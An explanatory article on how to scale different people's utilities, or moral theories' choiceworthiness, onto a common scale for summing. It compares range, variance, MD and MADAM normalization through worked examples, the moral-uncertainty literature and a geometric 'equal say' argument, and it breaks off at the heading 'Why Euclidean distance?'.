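# Scaling people's utilities for aggregation: variance normalization, equal gains and standard goods

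## Why utilities need a common scale

Utility normalization means putting several people's preferences on one numerical scale, so that a decision-maker can add them up and find the option with the highest total. The problem belongs to welfare economics and ethics, and it arises wherever one choice has to serve many people, such as a tax reform, a rule for allocating donor organs, or software that learns from its users' ratings. It exists because a utility function, the set of numbers that represents one person's preferences, has no natural unit. Some rules fix the unit by equalizing how widely each person's utilities spread. Others equalize everyone's gain over a fallback outcome, or the value to each person of a standard good such as one dollar. The option with the highest total can depend on which rule is used.

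### Where the numbers come from

A ranking reveals very little about how strongly someone prefers one option to another. If Carla prefers a concert to a walk and a walk to a film, any three descending numbers represent her preferences equally well. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed how to learn more about a person's preferences by asking about gambles.

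Suppose Carla can choose between the walk for certain and a lottery that gives her the concert with probability p and the film otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and the walk when p is close to 0. At some value in between, say p = 0.6, she is indifferent. If we set the utility of the concert at 1 and the film at 0, the walk has a utility of 0.6. We can use the same procedure to assign a number to anything else she ranks between the film and the concert.

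It works if her preferences over gambles meet four conditions. First, she can compare any two gambles. Second, her comparisons are transitive. Third, mixing the same chance of some third gamble into two gambles never reverses her preference between them. Fourth, if she ranks one gamble above a second and the second above a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is better than the middle one and some other mixture is worse. She then always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) shows that this property can be proved just by swapping equivalent gambles for one another and multiplying out the probabilities.

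The endpoints of the scale were a free choice, though. Suppose Carla would like a weekend trip even more than the concert, and is indifferent between the concert and an even chance of the trip or the film. If we set the trip at 1 and keep the film at 0, the concert drops to 0.5 and the walk to 0.3. Every old number has halved, but Carla's preferences haven't changed. In general, if u represents someone's preferences over gambles, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. The expected value of a·u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so the gambles stay in the same order.

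Changing the scale preserves the ratios between differences in utility. On either of Carla's scales, the step from film to walk is one and a half times the step from walk to concert. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that such comparisons have a direct meaning in behaviour. The first step is larger because Carla prefers the walk for certain to an even chance of the concert or the film. But her choices between gambles don't show how her steps compare with anyone else's. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of Alice choosing between coffee and tea and Bob choosing between beer and vodka. Their utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference between her options is twice the difference between his.

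Suppose now that Carla has to spend the evening with Dev, whose utilities are 1 for the film, 0.5 for the walk and 0 for the concert.

| Option | Carla | Dev | Total | Total with Carla's numbers doubled | Total with Carla's numbers halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| Walk | 0.6 | 0.5 | **1.1** | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Concert | 1 | 0 | 1 | **2** | 0.5 |

Each of the three options wins in one column, even though all three columns describe the same two people. The walk wins when Carla's numbers are multiplied by anything between about 0.83 and 1.25. The film wins below that range and the concert wins above it. The halved column also uses the scale that came from measuring Carla against a weekend trip, which nobody has offered her.

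Unlike the choice of unit, the choice of zero point doesn't affect how a sum ranks the options. Adding 10 to all of Carla's utilities raises every total by 10. So, as Harsanyi notes, a rule that maximizes a sum needs comparable units but not comparable zeros. A rule based on the utility of the worst-off person needs comparable levels instead.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

One might hope that a few reasonable principles would settle the multipliers. The best-known attempt to derive a sum of utilities from principles is the aggregation theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three premises. Each individual's ranking of gambles meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The overall, social ranking meets them too. And the social ranking respects unanimity: if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall,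 and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Then there are positive weights w₁, …, wₙ such that the social ranking follows the weighted sum

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof for two people shows where the weights come from. To apply it to Carla and Dev, suppose each will receive a separate present and has a utility scale running from 0 for the worst present to 1 for the best. There are two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, the coin decides whether both get a decent present or both get their worst. In the second, it decides which of them gets the decent present and which gets the worst. Carla has the same even chance of a decent present either way, and so does Dev, so by unanimity the two gambles are equally good.

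If the outcome where both get their worst presents counts as zero, it follows that social value is additive, so giving decent presents to both is worth the value of giving one to Carla alone plus the value of giving one to Dev alone. The value of giving a decent present to Carla alone is her utility for it multiplied by a constant, her weight, which is the social value of the outcome where she gets her best present and Dev gets his worst. The three premises don't determine this weight, because a person can accept them all whether they think that outcome is splendid or barely better than both getting their worst.

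So the theorem gives the form of the rule but not the weights. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, note that Harsanyi "does not identify the weights", and they add further axioms to determine them. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi on other points but accepts that his premises lead at most to a weighted utilitarianism. We can write W as an unweighted sum by choosing each person's unit to absorb the weight, but this only hides the choice of weights in the choice of units.

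One way to get a common scale is to start with levels of well-being that are already comparable between people, and require that swapping who has which level makes no difference to how good an outcome is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that everyone then shares a single utility scale, apart from constants that drop out when outcomes are compared. But this method depends on facts such as whether Carla is as well off as Dev, which cannot be derived from preferences over gambles.

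### What a normalization is

A normalization supplies the weights by a formula. Pick some feature s(u) of a utility function that scales along with its unit, so that s(a·u + b) = a·s(u), and give each person the weight 1/s(u). The social total is then

u₁/s(u₁) + u₂/s(u₂) + … + uₙ/s(uₙ).

Doubling all of Carla's numbers now doubles s as well, and the two cancel. Whoever writes down her utilities can use any unit without affecting the result. (If Carla is indifferent among all the options then s may be zero, but in that case she has no stake in the choice and can be left out.)

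The cancellation works for any s with the right scaling, so it gives no reason to prefer one s to another. Yet the choice can change the result considerably, as a recent medical case illustrates. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes each stakeholder's utility as a list of weights on the features of an outcome, scales each list to a Euclidean length of 1, and averages the lists. The paper notes that one could equally scale each list so that its weights add up to 1. Suppose there are two stakeholders and two features, with weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Both lists already have length 1, and their average is (0.8, 0.4), which gives the first feature twice the weight of the second. If the weights must add up to 1, the second list becomes roughly (0.43, 0.57), and the average gives the first feature two and a half times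 the weight of the second, even though neither stakeholder's preferences have changed.

Many normalizations take s to be a measure of how spread out a person's utilities are, such as the gap between the utilities of their best and worst options (range normalization) or the standard deviation of their utilities (variance normalization). The *reference set* is the collection of options over which the rule measures spread, and the *reference distribution* is the weight each option gets in the measurement. The range depends only on the reference set, while the standard deviation also depends on the weights.

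An example that Peitler and Schlag take from the economist David Pearce shows why the reference set matters. Someone has to choose between x and y on behalf of five children. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the reference set contains only x and y, range normalization sets every child's utility gap between x and y to 1, and x wins by four to one. Now add four hypothetical options, in each of which a different one of the first four children dies and everyone else gets 1,001 toys. For those four children, the gap between x and y becomes a tiny fraction of the new range, while the fifth child's gap stays close to 1, so y wins. The wider set gives the sensible answer here, but it is harder to say which set to use in general.

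### Adding up moral theories

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty face a problem with the same structure. A person unsure which moral theory is right has some credence in each, meaning a probability that it is true. Each theory assigns options a degree of choiceworthiness, which is how strong the reasons for an option are if that theory is true. A popular proposal is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is its average choiceworthiness across the theories, weighted by the person's credence in each. Theories take the place of people and choiceworthiness that of utility, while credences act as an extra set of weights.

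Moral theories can be rescaled in the same way as Carla's utilities. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call a theory interval-scale measurable when its choiceworthiness function CW can be replaced by k·CW + c, with k positive, without changing the theory's content. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a person can save five people by killing one, and divides their credence evenly between classical utilitarianism and a theory that forbids killing the innocent. The killing is better by a margin of four lives under utilitarianism, and worse by some margin under the other theory. Which option has the higher expected choiceworthiness depends on which margin is larger, but neither theory contains an exchange rate between lives and violated prohibitions.

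A natural-looking exchange rate between two theories' utilities can let one theory determine almost every decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average well-being, and total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum. If the two theories have equal stakes in worlds with one inhabitant, the stakes for total utilitarianism in a world of billions are so much larger that it determines almost every real decision about population size, even for someone who thinks it much less likely to be right. If the stakes are instead equal in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, average utilitarianism determines almost all of these decisions.

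The parallel between people and moral theories is limited because people who meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions have utilities with meaningful differences, while some moral theories only classify acts as permitted or forbidden, or rank them without specifying how much better one is than another. Normalization can't be applied to such a theory until someone assigns sizes to those differences.

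### Three readings of a normalization

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three different claims that someone proposing a normalization might be making for it. An objection that defeats one of these claims can be irrelevant to another.

The normalized numbers can be read as true comparisons of how strong people's preferences are. Range normalization, for instance, would then mean that the distance from worst to best is in fact the same size for everybody. Many economists deny that there are any such facts, and Harsanyi names Lionel Robbins as a very influential opponent. Harsanyi thought that people compare utilities all the time, as when someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert wonders which friend would enjoy it most. They estimate how a person's character and circumstances shape their satisfactions, and he held that these estimates can be badly wrong without being meaningless.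 Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* also defends real comparisons and draws on Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness.

Neither of these routes uses a measure of spread. If they work, a statistical rule has to agree with their results, and it is hard to see why it would, since it gives a person with mild tastes about everything the same normalized range as a person with strong ones. A true comparison should also stay the same from one decision to the next, and it won't under a rule that recalculates its units for every new set of options.

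*A fair way of counting.* On this reading, the proposer may grant that some people's preferences are stronger and still refuse to give those people more influence. The standard worry is the "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so strong that a sum reflecting their true strength would give that person nearly everything. The fact that the monster really does care more is no objection to a rule meant to ignore strength of preference. This reading is harder to apply to moral theories, since a theory can hardly be treated unfairly in the way a person can. If a theory implies that the stakes of a decision are low, there is a case for recording them as low.

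Perhaps there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger, but people still need a common scale to reach an agreement. The scale would then be a convention, which can be arbitrary even though it can't be false. Range voting, in which every voter scores the candidates between the same two limits, makes sense as such a convention. Luce and Raiffa remarked in 1957 that two people seem to have no "outside thing" against which both could measure their utilities. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) look for one in order to say when treating utilities as comparable is at least justifiable. They look for a way of changing outcomes that is specified without reference to anyone's preferences and raises every person's utility by the same amount wherever it applies. Adding a unit of some good can do this if everyone values each extra unit equally, whatever else they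 have. Caradonna and Raines don't claim that the resulting numbers measure what people feel. They also find that several common units can be available at once and usually produce different social rankings, so choosing among them still takes an economic or ethical argument.

### A running example

To compare the rules, suppose Ana and Ben must choose one of four options, P, Q, R and S. These four make up the reference set, and each has a weight of one quarter.

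| Option | Weight | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| S | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Ana cares only about getting P. Ben is equally happy with Q or R and doesn't value the other two options. The 1 in each column marks the top of that person's own scale, and multiplying Ben's column by 5 would represent the same preferences. A normalization determines what multiple of Ben's column to add to Ana's.

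## Measures of spread and the scalings they give

The multiple for Ben's column depends on which measure of spread we use for s(u). *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares six. Three depend on a person's best or worst option, and the other three average over all the options. In the formulas below, u(x) is the utility of option x, p(x) is its weight in the reference distribution, and μ is the mean utility, Σ p(x)u(x).

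### Rules that depend on the best or worst option

Range normalization uses

s(u) = max u − min u.

If we also move everyone's worst option to zero, each person's utilities run from 0 to 1, so economists often call this the zero-one rule. Its origin is unclear. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, report that Kenneth Arrow credited it to Abraham Kaplan in 1951, apparently based on a conversation, and that economists have criticized it almost as often as they have used it. One complaint is that there may be no best option from which to measure the range, as when people always want more consumption and nothing limits how much they could have.

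Adding up zero-one utilities is also called *relative utilitarianism*, and several economists have derived it from axioms. In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) measure each person's utilities as in Carla's case, with the person's best and worst options as the endpoints. They measure the strength of a person's preference between two gambles by the difference in utility on this scale. Under their impartiality axiom, if two people have opposed preferences of equal strength between two gambles and everyone else is indifferent, the gambles are equally good overall. Together with Harsanyi's premises and a condition that people's preferences are sufficiently independent of one another, this axiom gives range normalization. But the result depends heavily on how strength is defined, and Karni and Weymark acknowledge that comparing people in this way is an ethical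 judgement. If we measured strength in standard deviations instead, the same axiom would give variance normalization.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart applied the rule to moral uncertainty in 2000, under the name Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In any decision, each theory's best available option counts as equally choiceworthy, and so does each theory's worst. *Moral Uncertainty* gives an example with two theories held with equal credence. The first scores options A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the second scores them at 0, 90 and 100. If we add the unscaled scores, C beats B by 100 to 99. Lockhart's principle shrinks the second theory's scores to 0, 9 and 10. B, which is nearly the best option under both theories, then wins with 18 against 10 each for A and C. Lockhart compared his principle to giving all qualified voters equal votes in an election, however strongly they feel.

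Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objected that the principle is arbitrary. We could just as well equalize the gap between the maximum and the mean:

s(u) = max u − μ.

Amartya Sen had made a similar objection to the zero-one rule in 1970. His alternative gives 0 to each person's worst option and makes the utilities of all the options add up to 1. When the options have equal weights and everyone has the same number of them, this comes to the same thing as using

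s(u) = μ − min u,

because the total is then just the number of options times the mean. Neither Sen nor Sepielli was recommending a rule. They were pointing out that range normalization has rivals that look equally fair. Both alternatives do have a simple meaning, though. Maximum minus mean is what a person gains by getting their favourite option instead of a random one, and mean minus minimum is what they lose by getting their worst.

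A close relative of Sen's rule is standard in computational social choice, the part of computer science that studies voting and the division of goods. Researchers commonly assume that each agent's utilities for all the items add up to 1, a convention called *unit-sum*. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects the usual reasons. Letting each voter spread a total of 1 over the options is a bit like giving everyone one vote, and it stops people from gaining influence by reporting enormous numbers. Another reason, which Aziz calls somewhat self-serving, is that without a limit on utilities there is little hope of proving that a voting rule comes reasonably close to the highest possible total utility.

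These are mostly reasons to normalize somehow, and they would support several other rules about equally well. Aziz also proves that if all utilities are positive and an outcome reaches at least half of the highest possible normalized total, no other outcome can more than double everyone's utility. Such an outcome would exceed the highest possible total. This guarantee doesn't depend on anyone's unit, because rescaling a person's utilities doesn't change whether theirs has more than doubled.

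### Rules that average over all the options

The variance of a utility function is the average squared distance from the mean,

σ² = Σ p(x)(u(x) − μ)²,

and the standard deviation σ is its square root. Variance normalization uses s(u) = σ. Ana's mean is 1/4. P lies 3/4 above it and the other three options lie 1/4 below it, so her variance is (9/16 + 3 × 1/16)/4 = 3/16 and her standard deviation is about 0.433. All of Ben's options lie 1/2 away from his mean, so his standard deviation is 0.5.

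Setting everyone's variance to 1 is the same as setting everyone's standard deviation to 1, because variance is the square of standard deviation, which is never negative. To do this, we divide each person's utilities by σ rather than σ², since doubling the utilities doubles σ but quadruples σ².

If we subtract the mean before dividing, each utility becomes a *z-score*,

z(x) = (u(x) − μ)/σ,

which is the number of standard deviations by which an option lies above or below the person's mean. Ana's z-score is 1.73 for P and −0.58 for everything else. Ben's are 1 for Q and R and −1 for P and S. Subtracting the mean only moves the zero point, which doesn't matter for a sum.

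People use z-scores to compare figures from different settings, such as the publication counts of mathematicians and experimental physicists. Unlike ranks, z-scores preserve information about the distances between values. D'Agostino, Dardanoni and Ghiselli Ricci (2017), in *How to standardize (if you must)*, give an example with two lists of 100 values. The first consists of ten 6s, a 5 and eighty-nine 2s, and the second of nine 6s, a 3 and ninety 2s. The 3 ranks tenth in its list and the 5 eleventh, but the 5 has a z-score of 2.09 and the 3 only 0.55, because the 5 is close to the top values in its list and the 3 is close to the bottom ones.

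Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord proposed variance normalization, MD and MADAM in 2020 as new methods for utilities and moral theories. Variance normalization had a forerunner in voting theory, where Samuel Merrill suggested in 1988 that voters rate candidates from 0 to 100 and that each voter's ratings be converted to z-scores before being added up. Accurate Democracy's *Standard-Score Voting System* reproduces the passage, in which Merrill notes that Coleman had derived an equivalent procedure in 1982.

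Merrill was trying to remove a reason for voters to exaggerate. Suppose a voter values four candidates at 100, 70, 50 and 0 and thinks all pairs of candidates are equally likely to be in close contention. If the count adds raw ratings, her best ballot is 100, 100, 0, 0. If it adds z-scores, Merrill's formula gives that ballot an expected value of 80 and the honest ballot 97.1. The honest ballot's two middle ratings give it a smaller standard deviation, so dividing by it stretches the gaps between her ratings more. If some pairs are likelier than others, though, her best ballot may not match her true values exactly.

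Mean absolute difference, or MD, is the average gap between two options drawn independently:

s(u) = Σ p(x)p(y)|u(x) − u(y)|,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs, including each option paired with itself. Two draws give Ana different utilities only if exactly one of them is P, which has a probability of 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. The gap is then 1, so her MD is 0.375. The same calculation gives Ben 0.5.

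Mean absolute deviation around the median, or MADAM, is the average distance from the median m:

s(u) = Σ p(x)|u(x) − m|.

Ana's median is 0 and only P differs from it, so her MADAM is 0.25. Ben has two options at 0 and two at 1, so any number between 0 and 1 is a median for him, and each gives a MADAM of 0.5. MD and MADAM use distances, while the variance uses squared distances, so extreme options affect MD and MADAM less than they affect the variance.

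### Ana and Ben under the six rules

On the original scales, Ana prefers P to Q by 1 and Ben prefers Q to P by 1. Dividing by each person's measure of spread gives the following gaps.

| Rule | Ana's spread | Ben's spread | Ana's gap, P over Q | Ben's gap, Q over P | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Maximum minus mean | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 | Q |
| Mean minus minimum | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | P |
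| Variance | 0.433 | 0.5 | 2.31 | 2 | P |
| MD | 0.375 | 0.5 | 2.67 | 2 | P |
| MADAM | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | P |

(Ana and Ben are both indifferent between Q and R, so R always does exactly as well as Q. S always comes last.)

Ana and Ben each have only two levels of utility, so their spreads differ only because of k, the share of options at the top level, which is a quarter for Ana and a half for Ben. The range is 1 for any k, which explains the tie. Maximum minus mean is 1 − k. This is larger for Ana, whose single good option is far above her mean, so dividing by it gives her less influence than Ben. Mean minus minimum is k, the standard deviation is √(k(1 − k)), MD is 2k(1 − k), and MADAM is the smaller of k and 1 − k. These four measures are all smaller for Ana than for Ben, so dividing by any of them gives her the larger gap.

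If Ana's tastes were reversed, so that P was the one option she wanted to avoid, k would be three quarters. Her gap between P and Q would rise from 1.33 to 4 under maximum minus mean and fall from 4 to 1.33 under mean minus minimum. It would stay the same under the other four rules.

### Mirror images and outliers

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use this kind of reversal to test the rules on moral theories. They judge a rule by whether theories held with equal credence get equal influence on decisions. A *top-heavy* theory puts most options near the top of its scale and a few very far down. A consequentialist theory might be top-heavy if it had a low upper limit on value and a very low lower limit. A *bottom-heavy* theory does the reverse, putting most options near the bottom and a few far above. Since the two differ only in sign, it is hard to see why either should have more influence.

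The other test compares *bipolar* and *outlier* theories. A bipolar theory divides the options into two clusters, with little difference in value within each. One example is a view on which violating rights is wrong, everything else is permissible, and no wrong act is much worse than another. On an outlier theory, most options are about equally good, but a few are extremely good and a few are extremely bad.

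As a numerical example, suppose there are ten equally weighted options, scored from 0 to 1. The top-heavy theory has nine options at 1 and one at 0, and the bottom-heavy theory has the reverse. The bipolar theory has five at each end. The outlier theory has one at each end and eight at 0.5. The table shows the gap between each theory's best and worst options after normalization.

| Rule | Top-heavy | Bottom-heavy | Bipolar | Outlier |
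| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum minus mean | 10 | 1.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean minus minimum | 1.1 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Variance | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| MD | 5.6 | 5.6 | 2 | 5.6 |
| MADAM | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

The mirror-image test counts against maximum minus mean and mean minus minimum, because each gives one of the two theories about nine times the scale of the other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues see no case for treating rare, extremely good options differently from rare, extremely bad ones, which could have justified the difference in scale.

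Range normalization passes this test but has trouble with the other one. Under the bipolar theory, two randomly drawn options have an even chance of differing by the full range. Under the outlier theory, most pairs don't differ at all. If both theories have the same range, many more decisions have large stakes under the bipolar theory, and it will usually determine the choice when the two conflict. Variance, MD and MADAM all compensate by giving the outlier theory a wider range.

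### Sophie and the murderer at the door

A more concrete case shows how bad this can get. Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% credence in a bounded form of utilitarianism, whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying, which utilitarianism requires her to do.

Range normalization makes the absolutist's gap between a permitted act and a lie as large as the whole utilitarian scale. If a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, this gap equals 20 billion lives. At Sophie's 1% credence in absolutism, the expected loss from lying is 200 million lives, against the lives of a family of perhaps four. Even at a credence of 0.000001%, the expected loss is 200 lives, so under this scaling she still shouldn't lie. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find this result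 incredible and reject range normalization because of it.

The objection depends on measuring the range over every option Sophie might ever face. Lockhart's version of range normalization uses only the options in the decision at hand. If these are just lying and telling the truth, they differ by 1 on each theory, so the theory with 99% credence determines the choice. The case therefore counts against range normalization over a wide reference set, but not against Lockhart's version.

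After these cases, variance, MD and MADAM remain as candidates, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't think more cases of this kind can decide among them. The three differ in how much weight they give each type of theory. For example, MADAM gives bipolar theories comparatively less weight than the other two do, and MD gives top-heavy and bottom-heavy theories slightly more weight relative to outlier theories than variance does. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find it unclear which of these results is right. They also point out that some untested rule might do equally well, or some untested case might count against one of the three, so they turn to formal definitions of equal say.

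Their caution seems right for examples where the extremes are fairly common, as in the table. But the three rules give very different results when the extremes are rare. If the outlier theory puts one option in a hundred at each end and the rest in the middle, its range becomes about 14 under variance, 50 under MD and 100 under MADAM. An evenly split bipolar theory has a range of 2 under all three.

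Sophie's case can be much more lopsided than that. Suppose the absolutist theory forbids half of all options, so that a lie is two standard deviations worse than a permitted act. Suppose the utilitarian extremes, good and bad together, have a weight of one in a trillion. These extremes alone still give the utilitarian scale a standard deviation of 10,000 lives, because the variance squares their enormous distance from the mean. The lie is then as bad as the loss of 20,000 lives. At 1% credence in the absolutist theory, that is equivalent to an expected loss of 200 lives, so Sophie should not lie under variance normalization, just as under range normalization. Under MD or MADAM, the same extremes add less than a tenth of a life to the badness of the lie. If her ordinary options differ by only a few lives, she can lie to save her family.

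## Equal say as distance from indifference

Variance normalization implies that Sophie should not lie in the lopsided version of her case, while MADAM can allow her to save her family. To choose between such results, we need an account of what a normalization should achieve. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* uses the *principle of equal say*, which requires that theories held with equal credence have equal influence. *Moral Uncertainty* adds that influence should be proportional to credence over a wide range of decisions rather than in each one. A theory can therefore have a lot of influence on decisions about lying and little on decisions about taxes.

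The motivation is neutrality between theories. If someone is nearly certain of one theory, whether utilitarian, contractualist or a form of virtue ethics, a method for handling moral uncertainty shouldn't generally recommend acts that are very bad according to that theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe two cases in which a natural-looking common scale leads to such recommendations.

### How a choice of unit can silence a theory

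One is the clash between average and total utilitarianism described earlier. Suppose a policy would quadruple a population of 8 billion but halve everyone's well-being from 10 to 5. Average well-being falls by 5, while total well-being rises by 80 billion. If we make the two theories agree about worlds with one inhabitant, where the average and the total are the same number, we can compare the two changes directly. The policy then has the higher expected choiceworthiness if the decision-maker's credence in total utilitarianism is above about 1 in 16 billion. If we instead make the theories agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, one unit of average well-being counts for as much as 10¹⁰⁰ units of total well-being. The policy then has the higher expected choiceworthiness only if the credence in average utilitarianism is below about 10⁻⁹⁰.

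The other case involves a near-absolutist theory, on which it is wrong to lie unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Someone has a credence of 0.0001% in this theory and puts the rest in utilitarianism. Saving lives is valuable on both theories, so it seems natural to let a life count the same on each. A lie is then as bad in expectation as losing a millionth of 10¹⁰⁰ lives, or 10⁹⁴, so this person shouldn't lie even to save everyone on Earth.

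Dividing by spread avoids this. If half of all options involve a lie, lying is again about two standard deviations worse than telling the truth. With a utilitarian standard deviation of 1,000 lives, that is equivalent to losing 2,000 lives. At a credence of one in a million, the expected loss from lying is 0.002 lives.

### Can anyone be unfair to a theory?

Equal say sounds like a principle of fairness, and Sepielli objected that fairness is hard to apply to theories. A voter has a legitimate complaint if her ballot counts for less than her neighbour's, but nobody has one if Kantianism has less influence on a calculation than other theories. We might call a person unfair to Kantianism for giving it too little credence, but the remedy is to raise the credence, not to change the scale. Nor does fairness justify inflating the stakes when a theory implies that they are low.

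The objection is strong if the normalized numbers are meant to show how theories truly compare. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree about whether equal say bears on that question. They agree that it can help settle how a person should act, especially when no true comparison exists. *Moral Uncertainty* develops this reply. If there is no fact about how units of average utilitarianism convert into units of total utilitarianism, it makes no sense to say that one theory has higher stakes in general. Anyone weighing the two must still pick a conversion rate, and equal say is a way to pick one without favoring either theory.

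The reply works best when we don't know how two theories' units compare. The near-absolutist case is different, because the near-absolutist theory and utilitarianism do seem to share a unit, the value of a life. Rescaling them means overriding an apparent comparison because its consequences are hard to accept. That may be reasonable, but the trouble comes from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous stake, which can also happen within a single theory. If a stranger promises to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives in return for a favour, a utilitarian who gives the promise a one-in-a-million chance of being true has the same problem, and normalization can't help because there is only one scale.

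### Influence as distance

The principle is vague without a definition of influence. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a geometric one in *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013), an unpublished manuscript that grew out of conversations about moral uncertainty. Both the book and the 2020 paper use his argument.

It begins by treating a utility function as a point in space, with the utility of each option as a coordinate. Ana's point is (1, 0, 0, 0) and Ben's is (0, 1, 1, 0). With only two options, we could plot each person's point on an ordinary graph, but n options require n dimensions.

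Someone indifferent among all the options gives each the same number c, so their point is (c, c, …, c). These points form a straight line, which on a two-option graph is the diagonal. A person on the line has no influence, because adding c to every option's total doesn't change the order of the totals.

The crucial premise is that a person's influence is the distance from their point to the nearest point on this line. If we multiply Ana's utilities by 0.1, then by 0.01 and so on, her point approaches the line and her effect on the totals shrinks toward zero. Doubling her utilities doubles both her distance from the line and the gaps she adds between the options' totals. Influence can also grow when a person starts to care about more options. If Ana started to value Q as well, she would keep her influence over P and gain some over Q.

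*Moral Uncertainty* explains the premise in terms of credit. Every theory starts at indifference with the same amount of credit, and moving its scores away from indifference uses the credit up. Equal say then means that all theories end up the same distance from indifference. The rule this gives depends on how we measure distance.

### Three distances and three rules

Start with ordinary straight-line distance, also called Euclidean or l² distance. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (u₁, …, uₙ) to (c, …, c) is

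Σ(uᵢ − c)² = Σ(uᵢ − μ)² + n(μ − c)².

To get the right-hand side, write uᵢ − c as (uᵢ − μ) + (μ − c) and square it. The cross term is 2(μ − c)Σ(uᵢ − μ), which is zero because the deviations from a mean add up to zero. Only the last term on the right depends on c, and it vanishes when c = μ. The nearest indifferent point therefore gives every option the person's mean utility, and the distance to it is

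√(Σ(uᵢ − μ)²) = √n · σ.

When everyone has utilities for the same n options, √n is the same for each person, so equal distances mean equal standard deviations, which is variance normalization.

The l¹ distance between two points is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates, so the distance from a person's point to (c, …, c) is Σ|uᵢ − c|. If more than half the options lie above c, raising c slightly shortens more of these differences than it lengthens, and if more than half lie below, lowering c does the same. The sum is therefore smallest when c is a median, where it equals n times MADAM.

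The l∞ distance counts only the largest difference, max|uᵢ − c|. This is always at the person's best or worst option, so the nearest c is halfway between those two utilities. The distance is then half the range, and equalizing it across people gives range normalization.

For Ana and Ben, the three distances work out as follows.

| Distance | Nearest c for Ana | Nearest c for Ben | Ana's distance | Ben's distance | Ana's gap between P and Q as a multiple of Ben's, after rescaling |
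| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| l² | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.87 | 1 | 1.15 |
| l¹ | 0 | Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| l∞ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

### When option sets differ in size

The proof in the 2020 paper equates the Euclidean distance from the diagonal with the standard deviation, but the distance is √n times the standard deviation, where n is the number of options. In the paper's two-option example, a theory that scores the options at −4 and 1 has a standard deviation of 2.5 but lies 3.54 from the diagonal. This error is harmless as long as everyone has the same options, because the factor √n cancels.

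Equalizing distance from indifference and equalizing variance give different results when people rate different numbers of options. Suppose Ana has rated 4 films and Ben has rated 100, and their ratings have the same standard deviation. Ben is five times as far from indifference as Ana, because √100 is five times √4. Equalizing distance would shrink his scale to a fifth of hers, while equalizing variance would leave both scales unchanged.

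A similar problem arises for moral theories, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want to average the distances over all the decisions a person might face. Suppose someone is equally likely to face a decision with 4 options and one with 100. One theory has a standard deviation of 3 in the small decision and 1 in the large one, and another has the reverse. Both theories have an average standard deviation of 2, but their average distances are (2 × 3 + 10 × 1)/2 = 8 and (2 × 1 + 10 × 3)/2 = 16, so equalizing average distance would give the second theory half the scale of the first.

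We can remove the factor by multiplying each squared difference by the option's weight in the reference distribution. The distance is then √(Σp(x)(u(x) − c)²), and its smallest value is exactly σ. This also extends the argument to options with unequal weights. But the weights are now part of the definition of distance, so we can't derive them from the geometry.

### Why Euclidean distance?

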